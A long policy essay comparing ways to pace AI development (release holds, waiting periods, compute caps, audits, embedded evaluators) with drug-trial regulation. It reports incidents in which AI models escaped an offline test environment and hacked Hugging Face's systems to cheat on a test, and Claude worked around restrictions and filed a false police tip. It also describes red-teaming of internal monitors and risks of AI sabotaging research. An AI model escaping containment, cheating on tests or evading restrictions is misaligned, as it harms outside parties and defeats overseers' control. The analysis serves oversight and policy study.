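In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest public model, and a more powerful unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reported that the models escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. According to Willison, OpenAI had turned off the unreleased model's safeguards for the test.

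Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the agents responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's account gave a basic overview but did not list everything the models had done or name the unreleased model among them, and that executives at other AI companies were pressing for more detail. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating.

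A limit on releases would not have covered the unreleased model. It also would not have stopped OpenAI from testing GPT-5.6 Sol, because a longer hold would have kept that model from customers but not from OpenAI's own staff. Even a waiting period before a model may help with research might have made no difference, because both Anthropic's 14-day trial and Anna Wang's design allow safety testing during the wait. A rule on how securely developers must contain models during testing would have been more relevant.

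Anthropic disclosed a series of smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

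In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, so a limit on new releases would not have affected this case either. Both companies' incidents involved public models, and OpenAI's also involved an unreleased one. The incidents are evidence that internal use can harm outsiders, but not that a model becomes safer once it is released.

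Internal use may still carry extra risk because companies often run models with fewer protections than customers get. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Gioino (2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*) that in many cases companies had not deployed internal safeguards.

### Fewer people looking for faults

Most companies' safety policies focus on tests before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that this makes sense for cars and toys, whose main danger is to the buyer. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, as Hugging Face found.

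Keeping a model inside the company also means that most of the people who might find its faults cannot test it. For example, researchers at another company, Amazon, reported the weakness that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June.

Outsiders can examine a model that isn't on sale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October another METR employee and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and, according to METR, also found new vulnerabilities. A few skilled people with good access can evidently achieve a lot, but they choose what to look for and wouldn't think to test every way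 that millions of customers use a model.

These outsiders also need the developer's permission to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 for one of the indicators, using figures in the private report. Neither version was false, but readers of the public one could not tell how close to 2 the company thought the speed-up was.

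METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the speed-up meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have made that judgement with much confidence without access to the private report.

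Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no established standard to check against. Researchers first have to develop one, and they can't do that from other people's private judgements. In her view, admitting a few more auditors would not make up for keeping the evidence secret.

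### Power for those with access

Someone with a much better model than everyone else can find flaws in other people's software, do research faster or build competing products. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had the Mythos preview from April 2026. Most companies had to defend themselves with weaker tools.

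The Hugging Face break-in came partly from a model that the company could not have bought. Hugging Face responded using a Chinese model running on its own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

Unequal access can also protect people, as the April preview did by giving software maintainers a head start on attackers. That is a good reason to give chosen organisations access first, provided that the advantage is temporary and they use it to repair their software, but it doesn't justify a developer keeping the best model for its own use.

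According to Mills, some insiders nevertheless want to keep frontier models inside the companies permanently. Outsiders would get products for business, science or mathematics, but not the model itself. A hospital might buy a diagnosis, for example, but be unable to test the system on other cases. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. That criticism fits this plan well, but it is less fair to people who want companies to slow their internal work as well as their releases.

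### Theft of unreleased weights

Delaying a model's release makes theft of its weights more damaging, though it doesn't create the risk of theft. Customers who use a model through an app never receive its weights, so the company has to protect them whether or not it sells access. A thief who copies a released model's weights can use the model without its external safeguards and without paying for access. If the model is unreleased, the thief also gets abilities that no defender outside the company has, possibly before anyone outside knows they exist.

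A hold does reduce another kind of copying, distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The competitor needs access to the stronger model, so delaying its release also delays distillation. One of the AI Futures Project's reasons for slowing American development is that Chinese companies would have weaker models to steal or distill. A rule that only delayed releases would provide just part of that benefit, because companies would keep improving their internal models, which could still be stolen.

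Giving outsiders more access also creates a security risk. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models and later probed METR's computer systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. If dozens of evaluators had access to unreleased models, each would have to defend itself against thieves who currently concentrate on the developers.

### When a backlog produces a jump

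In AI policy, "overhang" means progress that companies could make quickly if a restriction ended. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a cap on the computing power used in training leads to a later burst of progress only if the cap ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and only if companies can catch up with where they would have been without it.

Catching up after a cap on training is difficult. A company learns from each training run how to do the next, and under a cap it also misses the revenue, staff and useful data that stronger models bring in. AI Impacts expects companies to make up some of the lost progress after a cap ends, but not all of it.

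After a hold on releases alone, the company has no such difficulty, because it has already trained the better model and only needs to put it on sale. If the hold lasts six months and ends all at once, customers get a jump of 7 points at Epoch AI's rate, or about 13 at 1.9 times that rate. The jump is smaller if lost sales slowed the company's research during the hold.

Several things can prevent a jump. The hold may be short. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks, which is about half a point of progress at Epoch AI's rate. The company may stop development as well as releases, so it has no better model waiting. Or its rivals may keep releasing models, so customers who switch to them get improvements in smaller steps.

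A company can also end the hold gradually. After six months without a release, it could release one saved version a month, each two months more advanced than the last. At Epoch AI's rate, customers would get steps of 2.3 points instead of one step of 7, and they would catch up after another six months. Customers would wait longer for the best model, and the company would have to prepare and support several versions that are no longer its best.

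A permanent hold on releases produces no jump, but outsiders would still feel the effects of the stronger models through the developer's products, research and accidents, because the developer would be using those models the whole time. AI Impacts argues that overhang doesn't matter under a permanent cap on training that nobody can evade, because companies never get to use the progress they could have made. That reasoning doesn't apply to a hold on releases, since the developer does use its progress.

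Information about unreleased models can make a jump in capability less of a shock. AI Impacts thinks that society largely needs wide use of a model to prepare for stronger ones, but that alarming demonstrations can partly substitute for it. For example, Anthropic announced in April what its Mythos preview could do, which gave organisations without access two months' notice before Fable 5 went on sale. If companies shared a new model with safety researchers, the researchers could get most of its benefit without a public release.

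### Letting the public go first

Under three proposals, a developer could use a model to build its next one only after the public had access to it. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap". The last column of the table below applies each proposal to Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which staff began using on 24 February 2026 and customers first got on 9 June. It assumes training ended on 24 February and ignores the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline.

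| Proposal | Models a company may use to build the next one | First date for Mythos-class models |
|---|---|---|
| Brinton | Any publicly released model | 9 June |
| Patel | Models that the public has had for at least 90 days | 7 September |
| AI Futures Project | Models that finished training nine months earlier | 24 November |

Brinton's rule would have delayed research use by fifteen weeks, the time between first internal use and launch. A company that could prepare launches faster would wait less. Brinton admits that his rule would not pace development by itself. The rule would appeal to companies because they could sell every model as soon as it was ready, so he expects little harm to their revenue. He also argues that hidden leads needlessly intensify the race, presumably because rivals who can't see each other's best models assume they are behind.

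Patel would amend Amodei's waiting period by requiring the model to be in public use during the wait, for at least 90 days. He hopes customers will expose alignment faults before those faults can affect the model's successor. He also expects public use to alert governments to what the models can do and keep the leading company from gaining too much power.

The AI Futures Project's proposal does not require companies to release a model, but the group expects them to because a model that can't be used for AI research for nine months is still worth selling. If a company released a model fifteen weeks after training, the public would have it for about five and a half months before the company could use it for research. The nine-month delay would also postpone any chance for a model capable of sabotaging AI research to do so. But a company could keep a model to itself for the nine months and then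 use it for research without ever releasing it. Patel's and Brinton's rules would prevent that.

### Whether it would push dangerous models into public hands

Under Patel's and Brinton's rules, a company has a new reason to release early, because delaying a launch also delays its research. If the model makes research 50 per cent faster, the company loses a third of the progress it would have made with the model in each week of delay. A company in a close race might accept weaker safeguards to avoid that loss. If the model's weights were downloadable, the company could not correct that mistake after release.

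Patel replies that his rule forces nobody to release anything. A company can take as long as it needs to make a model safe, provided it builds the successor with older models in the meantime. If the company never makes the model safe for the public, it can never use that model to build the successor. For such a model, the rule would work as a content rule of indefinite length, and some of the employees who spoke to Mills would probably welcome that.

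He also rejects the idea that a model can be too dangerous for customers but safe enough to build its successor. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He thinks a company must make a model safe for the public, and do more work besides, before trusting it to build its successor. He argues that if the company's monitoring can't catch a customer making a biological weapon, it can't be relied on to catch AI agents tampering with the next model's training data. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted part of this argument, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

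Patel is right about models that pursue goals of their own, but his argument is weaker for misuse. A model that does what it's told may be fairly safe with a few hundred researchers the company can identify and whose work it records, but could be dangerous if anyone in the world could use it. Anthropic's November release pause depends on this difference, since it lets internal use continue, including the research that Patel's rule would ban.

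When misuse is the only obstacle to release, a panel of outside testers could stand in for the public. This would keep a dangerous model off the market while letting independent people look for signs of misalignment. But it would give up much of what Patel wants from a release, since a panel would not alert voters or spread access to the model.

### Whether it would reward weak public versions

A company could also meet the requirement with a public version that few people can use fully, by setting a very high price, allowing only a few questions a day or blocking whole subjects. Patel accepts that the public version may differ from the internal one. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos in its research once the public had Fable.

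Public use of Fable would still reveal much about the underlying model's behavior, such as whether it hides mistakes or ignores instructions, but less about abilities that the safeguards block. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research so that foreign rivals couldn't use them to improve their own AI. Customers would then learn little about how well the model can build its successor, the ability that matters most to his rule.

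Legislators could make evasion harder by requiring the public version to use the same weights, setting a maximum price and a minimum number of customers, and counting only the days the model was available. They could also require the company to publish research benchmarks for the unrestricted version and let outside evaluators repeat them. Each condition would add enforcement work, and a price limit could stop a company from covering its costs on an expensive model.

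A simpler rule could require companies to disclose their best internal models' scores every month, instead of requiring them to release the models. The public would then know the size of the gap between internal and released models, which it can now estimate only from one chart about one company. Customers would still not get the stronger models, and faults that appear only in wide use would remain undiscovered. But the rule would not put a dangerous model on the market, and a company could not satisfy it by selling a deliberately weakened version.

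## Limits on computing power, and how any pace rule could be checked

The main alternative to timing releases is to limit the resources used to build new models, especially computing power, or compute. Developers use largely the same chips to build stronger models, make models safer and answer customers' questions. A compute cap limits the share of compute used to build stronger models. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. He reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift some of its compute from research to serving customers.

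### A 15 per cent cap

The most detailed plan is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project. It would cap capability research at 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027. Capability research includes experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training models, and using AI models to help with any of these. The freed compute would go mainly to customers. Larsen and Dean illustrate the shift with an imaginary company and a looser cap of 20 per cent.

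| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer traffic later used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that the 15 per cent cap would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

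A simple calculation gives a similar delay. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that research speed grows with the square root of the compute used for it. Cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 15 per cent, a reduction of more than three-quarters, would then roughly halve research speed, to 48 per cent of its former level. A slightly different formula, from Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives 51 per cent.

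The cap becomes less restrictive over time because it limits research to a share of the company's total compute, which is growing. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, according to Gan. At that rate, a company that cut research from 66 to 15 per cent of its compute would, after 13 months, be using as much compute for research as it did before the cap. In Gan's equations, progress that would have taken 18 months takes about 27 under the cap. The delay can approach 13 months but never exceed it, however long the cap lasts.

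To gain more time, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit the growth of the total. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can do. But the model excludes the case that worries supporters of pacing most, in which software improvements speed each other up without any new chips.

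Researchers disagree about how much compute matters. METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Once he counts those extra chips, AI's share falls below half, which strengthens the case for a cap on compute.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements, each found in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. He is more doubtful that compute caps alone would achieve much, but found that the compute needed to develop the more compute-intensive improvements doubled every year, so a cap might hold back future improvements more than past ones.

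### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August the AI Futures Project had proposed minimum shares instead of a cap. For example, a company would have to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, a third of what the November cap allows. Requiring companies to spend 100 per cent on customers would pause training, which the group regards as a stopgap.

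The 25 per cent would have to go to "transparent" safety research, with the code and results published. Auditors would then not have to judge whether each experiment was really about safety, because a company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would be reluctant to use their best unreleased methods in work they had to publish, so they might learn less about their strongest models. The group would therefore start at about 5 per cent, let auditors approve some secrecy case by case, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

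Any fixed share provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and the models can do more of the safety research. Ideally, it would limit each company's estimated risk of catastrophe, but it admits that officials could skew a risk estimate to punish a company they disliked. A fixed share treats every company alike, which matters given the government's unexplained order against Anthropic in June.

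### Who should give up compute for safety

Extra compute for safety research has to come from capability research or from customers, and Gan's paper compares the two. His imaginary company starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. During that period people may permanently lose control of AI. The danger per month is

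λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger from models of the current strength being in use, k is the danger of each further step up in strength, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up λ over the period gives the total hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Going slower adds months of exposure to h but gives S more time to grow.

A regulator may then move compute into safety research within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. If the regulator takes compute only from customers, and takes more of it early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. Early safety work is worth more because it reduces all the danger that follows. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well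 improves the result by less than one percentage point, so in this baseline nearly all the benefit comes without slowing AI. The AI Futures Project's plans, by contrast, give customers more compute.

The result depends on what happens to the research chips at the end of the period. If they can serve customers at once, any delay harms customers a great deal, and taking the safety compute from customers instead does less harm. Capability research should contribute too if the chips can't serve customers at once, or if it started with more than about 64 per cent of the compute. By Gan's reading of one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. For that company, taking the compute from capability research would do less harm.

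The fall from 75 to 51 per cent depends on assumed values rather than measured ones. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also followed that example in setting the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 per cent. He assumed that the danger ends when the 18 months of development are over, and that half of safety learning needs no compute of its own. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, the same policy cuts it to 14 per cent. If safety research achieves less than Gan assumes, the same equations give a smaller fall.

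### Training thresholds and taxes

A simpler rule would limit the size of a single training run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls compute thresholds one of the best options available for identifying models that need closer scrutiny. A government could turn a threshold into a pace rule by banning runs above it and raising it on a schedule. If the largest runs would otherwise quadruple each year and the threshold only doubled, the largest permitted run after two years would be a quarter of the size it would have been without the rule.

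A threshold on training runs does not slow research between them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that better methods would accumulate unused. A company could then apply them all at once when it was allowed to train, or someone could steal them in the meantime.

A progressive compute tax would charge a company a higher rate on each additional block of compute it uses for research. The tax would raise money, perhaps for safety work, and let companies decide which experiments were worth the price. But a company that expected to win an enormous market might pay almost any rate. Gan also cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risks.

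*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes layered limits on research compute together with a tax on deploying models above a given capability. If that tax applied only to sales, it would give companies another reason to keep their best models in-house.

### Caps work sooner, waiting periods later

Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, favour caps for their immediate effect and waiting periods for their long-term and structural benefits. A cap takes chips away from research on the first day, while a waiting period has little effect until models improve so fast that a two-month-old model is far behind.

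The table compares a two-month wait with a cap that halves research speed at every level of capability. Its figures are based on the assumption that research speed doubles at a steady rate, as in the earlier calculation for waiting periods. They don't include growth in the company's total compute, which would weaken the cap.

| Doubling time with no rule | With a two-month wait | With the cap | With both |
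|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.3 months | 12 months | 13.3 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 2 months | 3.1 months |
| Half a month | 1.4 months | 1 month | 2 months |

The cap slows progress more than the wait does until research speed is doubling every month, when the wait overtakes it. A longer wait would overtake the cap sooner. The nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project suggested in August would do so when research speed was doubling every four and a half months.

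The table leaves out the protection against sabotage that a wait gives. Under a cap, a company can still use its newest model to develop the successor immediately, though with fewer chips. Lifland and Dean would combine the two rules to get the benefits of both. They slightly prefer caps, but not firmly, and would back whichever rule was clearly easier to get adopted.

### Accounting for every chip

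Outsiders can't see how a company divides its compute, so Larsen and Dean begin with what they call verified compute allocation disclosures, which have four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. For research, it also records the code and data. For AI models working inside the company, it records which model did the work and which research jobs that model started.
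2. It converts the hours into a common unit, since chips differ greatly in speed. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and estimate how many chips stood idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to come up.
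4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Separating safety research from capabilities research is the hardest part, because a lot of research serves both purposes. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as safety research and also helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Tools for understanding a model's mistakes can help a developer make it more honest or more capable. The developer also knows much more than a regulator about why it is running an experiment.

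Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This makes the cap harder to evade, but it also forces some safety teams to compete with capability teams for the same 15 per cent. The August plan for published safety research avoids the problem of separating safety research from capability research, but companies would give up some secrecy that they may reasonably want.

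On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to mislead. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent. By the square-root rule, its research would then run 18 per cent faster than at 15 per cent. An audit that accurate could distinguish a company that had slowed down from one still using 66 per cent, but it couldn't settle a dispute over two or three percentage points.

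### What an inspector would have to see

| Rule | What an inspector must observe | Who can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between releases | The date of each public release, and whether it counts as major | Anyone |
| Waiting period | When each model finished training, which model does each internal job, and whether that job is capability research | The developer |
| Compute cap | All the company's chips, and the purpose of every sizeable job on them | The developer |

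Checking a release interval requires no inspectors inside the company, but Lifland argues that a waiting period requires almost the same accounting of chips as a cap on computing power, because an auditor who sees only some of the chips can't know which models are running on the rest. The same goes for a rule that officials must approve each training run.

The two internal rules still differ in what else the auditor must find out. To check a cap, the auditor has to add up the hours accurately, but doesn't need to know which model the researchers use or when its training ended. A waiting period requires the auditor to be able to recognise each model, though not to work out the exact shares.

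Under Anna Wang's design, the auditor can check the version a team is running against the hashes, or digital fingerprints, that the developer has filed, and confirm that that version's waiting period is over. A match doesn't show what the team is using the model for, and the filings alone can't prove that the developer filed every version.

Whistleblowers can report things that aren't in the logs, such as a manager's real reason for ordering an experiment. But they can't produce a reliable figure every two weeks, and they may not come forward if the law doesn't protect them. The AI Futures Project thinks that, with harsh enough penalties, protecting and interviewing staff might be enough to enforce its customer minimum, though it would prefer auditors as well.

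Penalties for false disclosures make a company check its own figures, although they reveal nothing directly. Larsen and Dean expect that a chief executive and board who were liable for a false disclosure would want to be very sure it was true. Larsen and Dean would put the first disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel with stronger penalties.

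The AI Futures Project believes that embedded auditors and government enforcement would be enough inside the United States. An international agreement would need checks built into the hardware, because a national government has far more ways to hide chips than a company does. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that CAISI and the industry set up a consortium to develop such technology and arrange the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

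### Embedded evaluators at work

Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors with employee-like access to a company's systems. They can follow a model through training and question the people who work on it. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in a developer's own procedures, such as monitoring that covers only some internal uses of a model. Apollo is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if the argument were accepted, but the point about timing is sound.

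Anthropic has begun with two different partners. One is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards under a partnership announced in September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a financial stake in any judgment about whether AI should slow down.

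Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which followed on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

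So far METR has estimated how much Anthropic's research has accelerated and reviewed the company's August risk report, using figures unavailable to the public. Certifying that every team has kept to a 14-day wait or a 15 per cent share is a different task, which would require continuous records of what the company's models and chips are doing. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers also had to trust METR's judgement on the central points.

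A month before the team received its access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, too small and too weak to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

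METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company, but the objection about its authority still holds. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily and could end the arrangement. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. A law that imposed a waiting period or a compute cap would have to set those standards, settle the funding, and give evaluators a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

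## Medicines: staggered dosing, trial phases and review deadlines

Drug regulators have a legal right to inspect, agreed standards of evidence and steady funding, all of which embedded evaluators at AI companies lack. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it, and time limits apply at several points in the process. None of these limits restricts how many medicines a company may launch in a year, so a company with ten successful drugs can put all ten on sale in the same month.

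### Time limits before and after approval

Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a trial plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives this application, or sooner with its agreement, unless it orders a "clinical hold". Companies once asked that holds not take effect until they had exhausted their appeals. The FDA defended immediate holds in its *New drug, antibiotic, and biologic drug product regulations*, arguing that 30 days leaves reviewers little time to decide.

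The trials then run in three phases. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares benefits with risks in several hundred to several thousand. No rule fixes how long a phase lasts, so the phases are content rules, but they can still take a long time. A painkiller trial can produce an answer in days, while a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks takes years because the researchers have to wait to see how many participants have one.

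Deadlines apply again when the company seeks approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to review goals in return. The FDA now aims to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications for new active ingredients within 10 months of the filing date, which is 60 days after the application arrives. For priority drugs the target is six months, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The agency can take three more months if the company sends in major new material during the review, as Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates* explains. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications from fiscal year 2024, and by September 2025 it was meeting eight of ten for those from fiscal year 2025.

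These deadlines limit how long the regulator can take, not how soon the company can release a drug. If the regulator misses one, the drug still can't be sold without approval. Before 1962, a new drug application in the United States took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress then changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold.

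| Stage | Time limit | If the FDA does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First human trial | 30 days after the application arrives | The trial may begin |
| Trial phases | None fixed in advance | The trials continue |
| Review for approval | 10 months after filing, or 6 for priority drugs | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | 15 days for the company to report a serious, unexpected reaction | Sales continue |

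The fees matter as much as the deadlines. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, so a rise in applications brings in money for more reviewers. An AI regulator with two evaluation teams and a growing queue would also need funding that grows with its workload. But an agency may hesitate to reject applications from companies whose fees pay its staff.

Monitoring continues after approval because even a large trial misses rare harms. If a side effect affects one user in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. Among a million users, about 100 would have it. According to Psychiatric Times, new reactions and interactions can also appear once use spreads beyond the trials. Besides the 15-day reports, companies send safety reports every three months for the first three years and yearly after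 that. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order further studies of a drug already on sale.

### Ten minutes between volunteers

Medicine's closest equivalent to a minimum interval is a gap between one person's first dose and the next person's. European regulators adopted this gap after a trial in London went badly wrong.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as high. Staff started infusing a new volunteer every ten minutes. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the six men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that the first severe headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with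 damaged lungs and failing kidneys, but all survived.

Ten minutes between doses was too short. If symptoms first appear s minutes after a dose and doses are t minutes apart, staff will have dosed s/t + 1 people (rounding s/t down) when the first person shows symptoms. With symptoms after an hour, a ten-minute gap exposes seven of the eight people. A 30-minute gap would have exposed three, and a two-hour gap only one. Even with a longer gap, a doctor would have had to recognise a headache and a fever as reasons to stop. The full severity became clear only the following night, so a gap of a day would have been much safer.

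British experts who reviewed the disaster recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to develop, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported. The European regulator later adopted the group's 22 recommendations, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*.

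The current version is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). It calls for one person in each group to receive the drug before the rest, or for two people to go first, one on the drug and one on placebo. A company can depart from this if it gives a clear scientific reason. The guideline doesn't fix the length of the gap that follows, which depends on how the drug moves through the body, what it does there and how uncertain the researchers are about it. A drug that acts quickly and clears within hours needs a shorter gap than an antibody that stays in the blood for weeks.

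When the gap ends, researchers must review everything they have learned before dosing anyone else. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe but non-serious reactions. Researchers conduct a similar review before each increase in dose. The trial plan must state the time between groups. It can allow staff to extend that time if new data worry them, but shortening the review time requires a formal amendment.

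A death in France in 2016 showed why the review is essential. A volunteer in Rennes who was taking repeated doses of an experimental drug went to hospital on a Sunday evening. The next morning, although there had been time to stop, staff gave the other volunteers in his group another dose. He died within a week, and several of the others fell ill. The European guideline now tells companies to inform investigators and participants of serious problems before the next planned dose.

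An AI waiting period could be chosen in the same way as the gap between doses in a medicine trial, and could likewise be easier to lengthen than to shorten. Developers know something about how long faults take to surface. The most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview came to light after its 24-hour hold, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip. A 14-day wait is long enough for faults that testers can find within days, but probably too short for rarer ones.

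Staggered dosing is a better precedent for releasing one model in stages than for spacing out a company's launches. It puts a gap between the first person to take a drug and those who take it later, but it doesn't delay the company's next drug. Project Glasswing similarly gave partners access to a model nine weeks before customers.

### Approvals just before a deadline

After PDUFA, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Critics suspected that reviewers were rushing. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008).

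They first found that the deadlines had changed the timing of the FDA's decisions, with approvals piling up in the last weeks before a deadline. They then compared drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, looking at what happened once patients were using them.

| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
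| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinues at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

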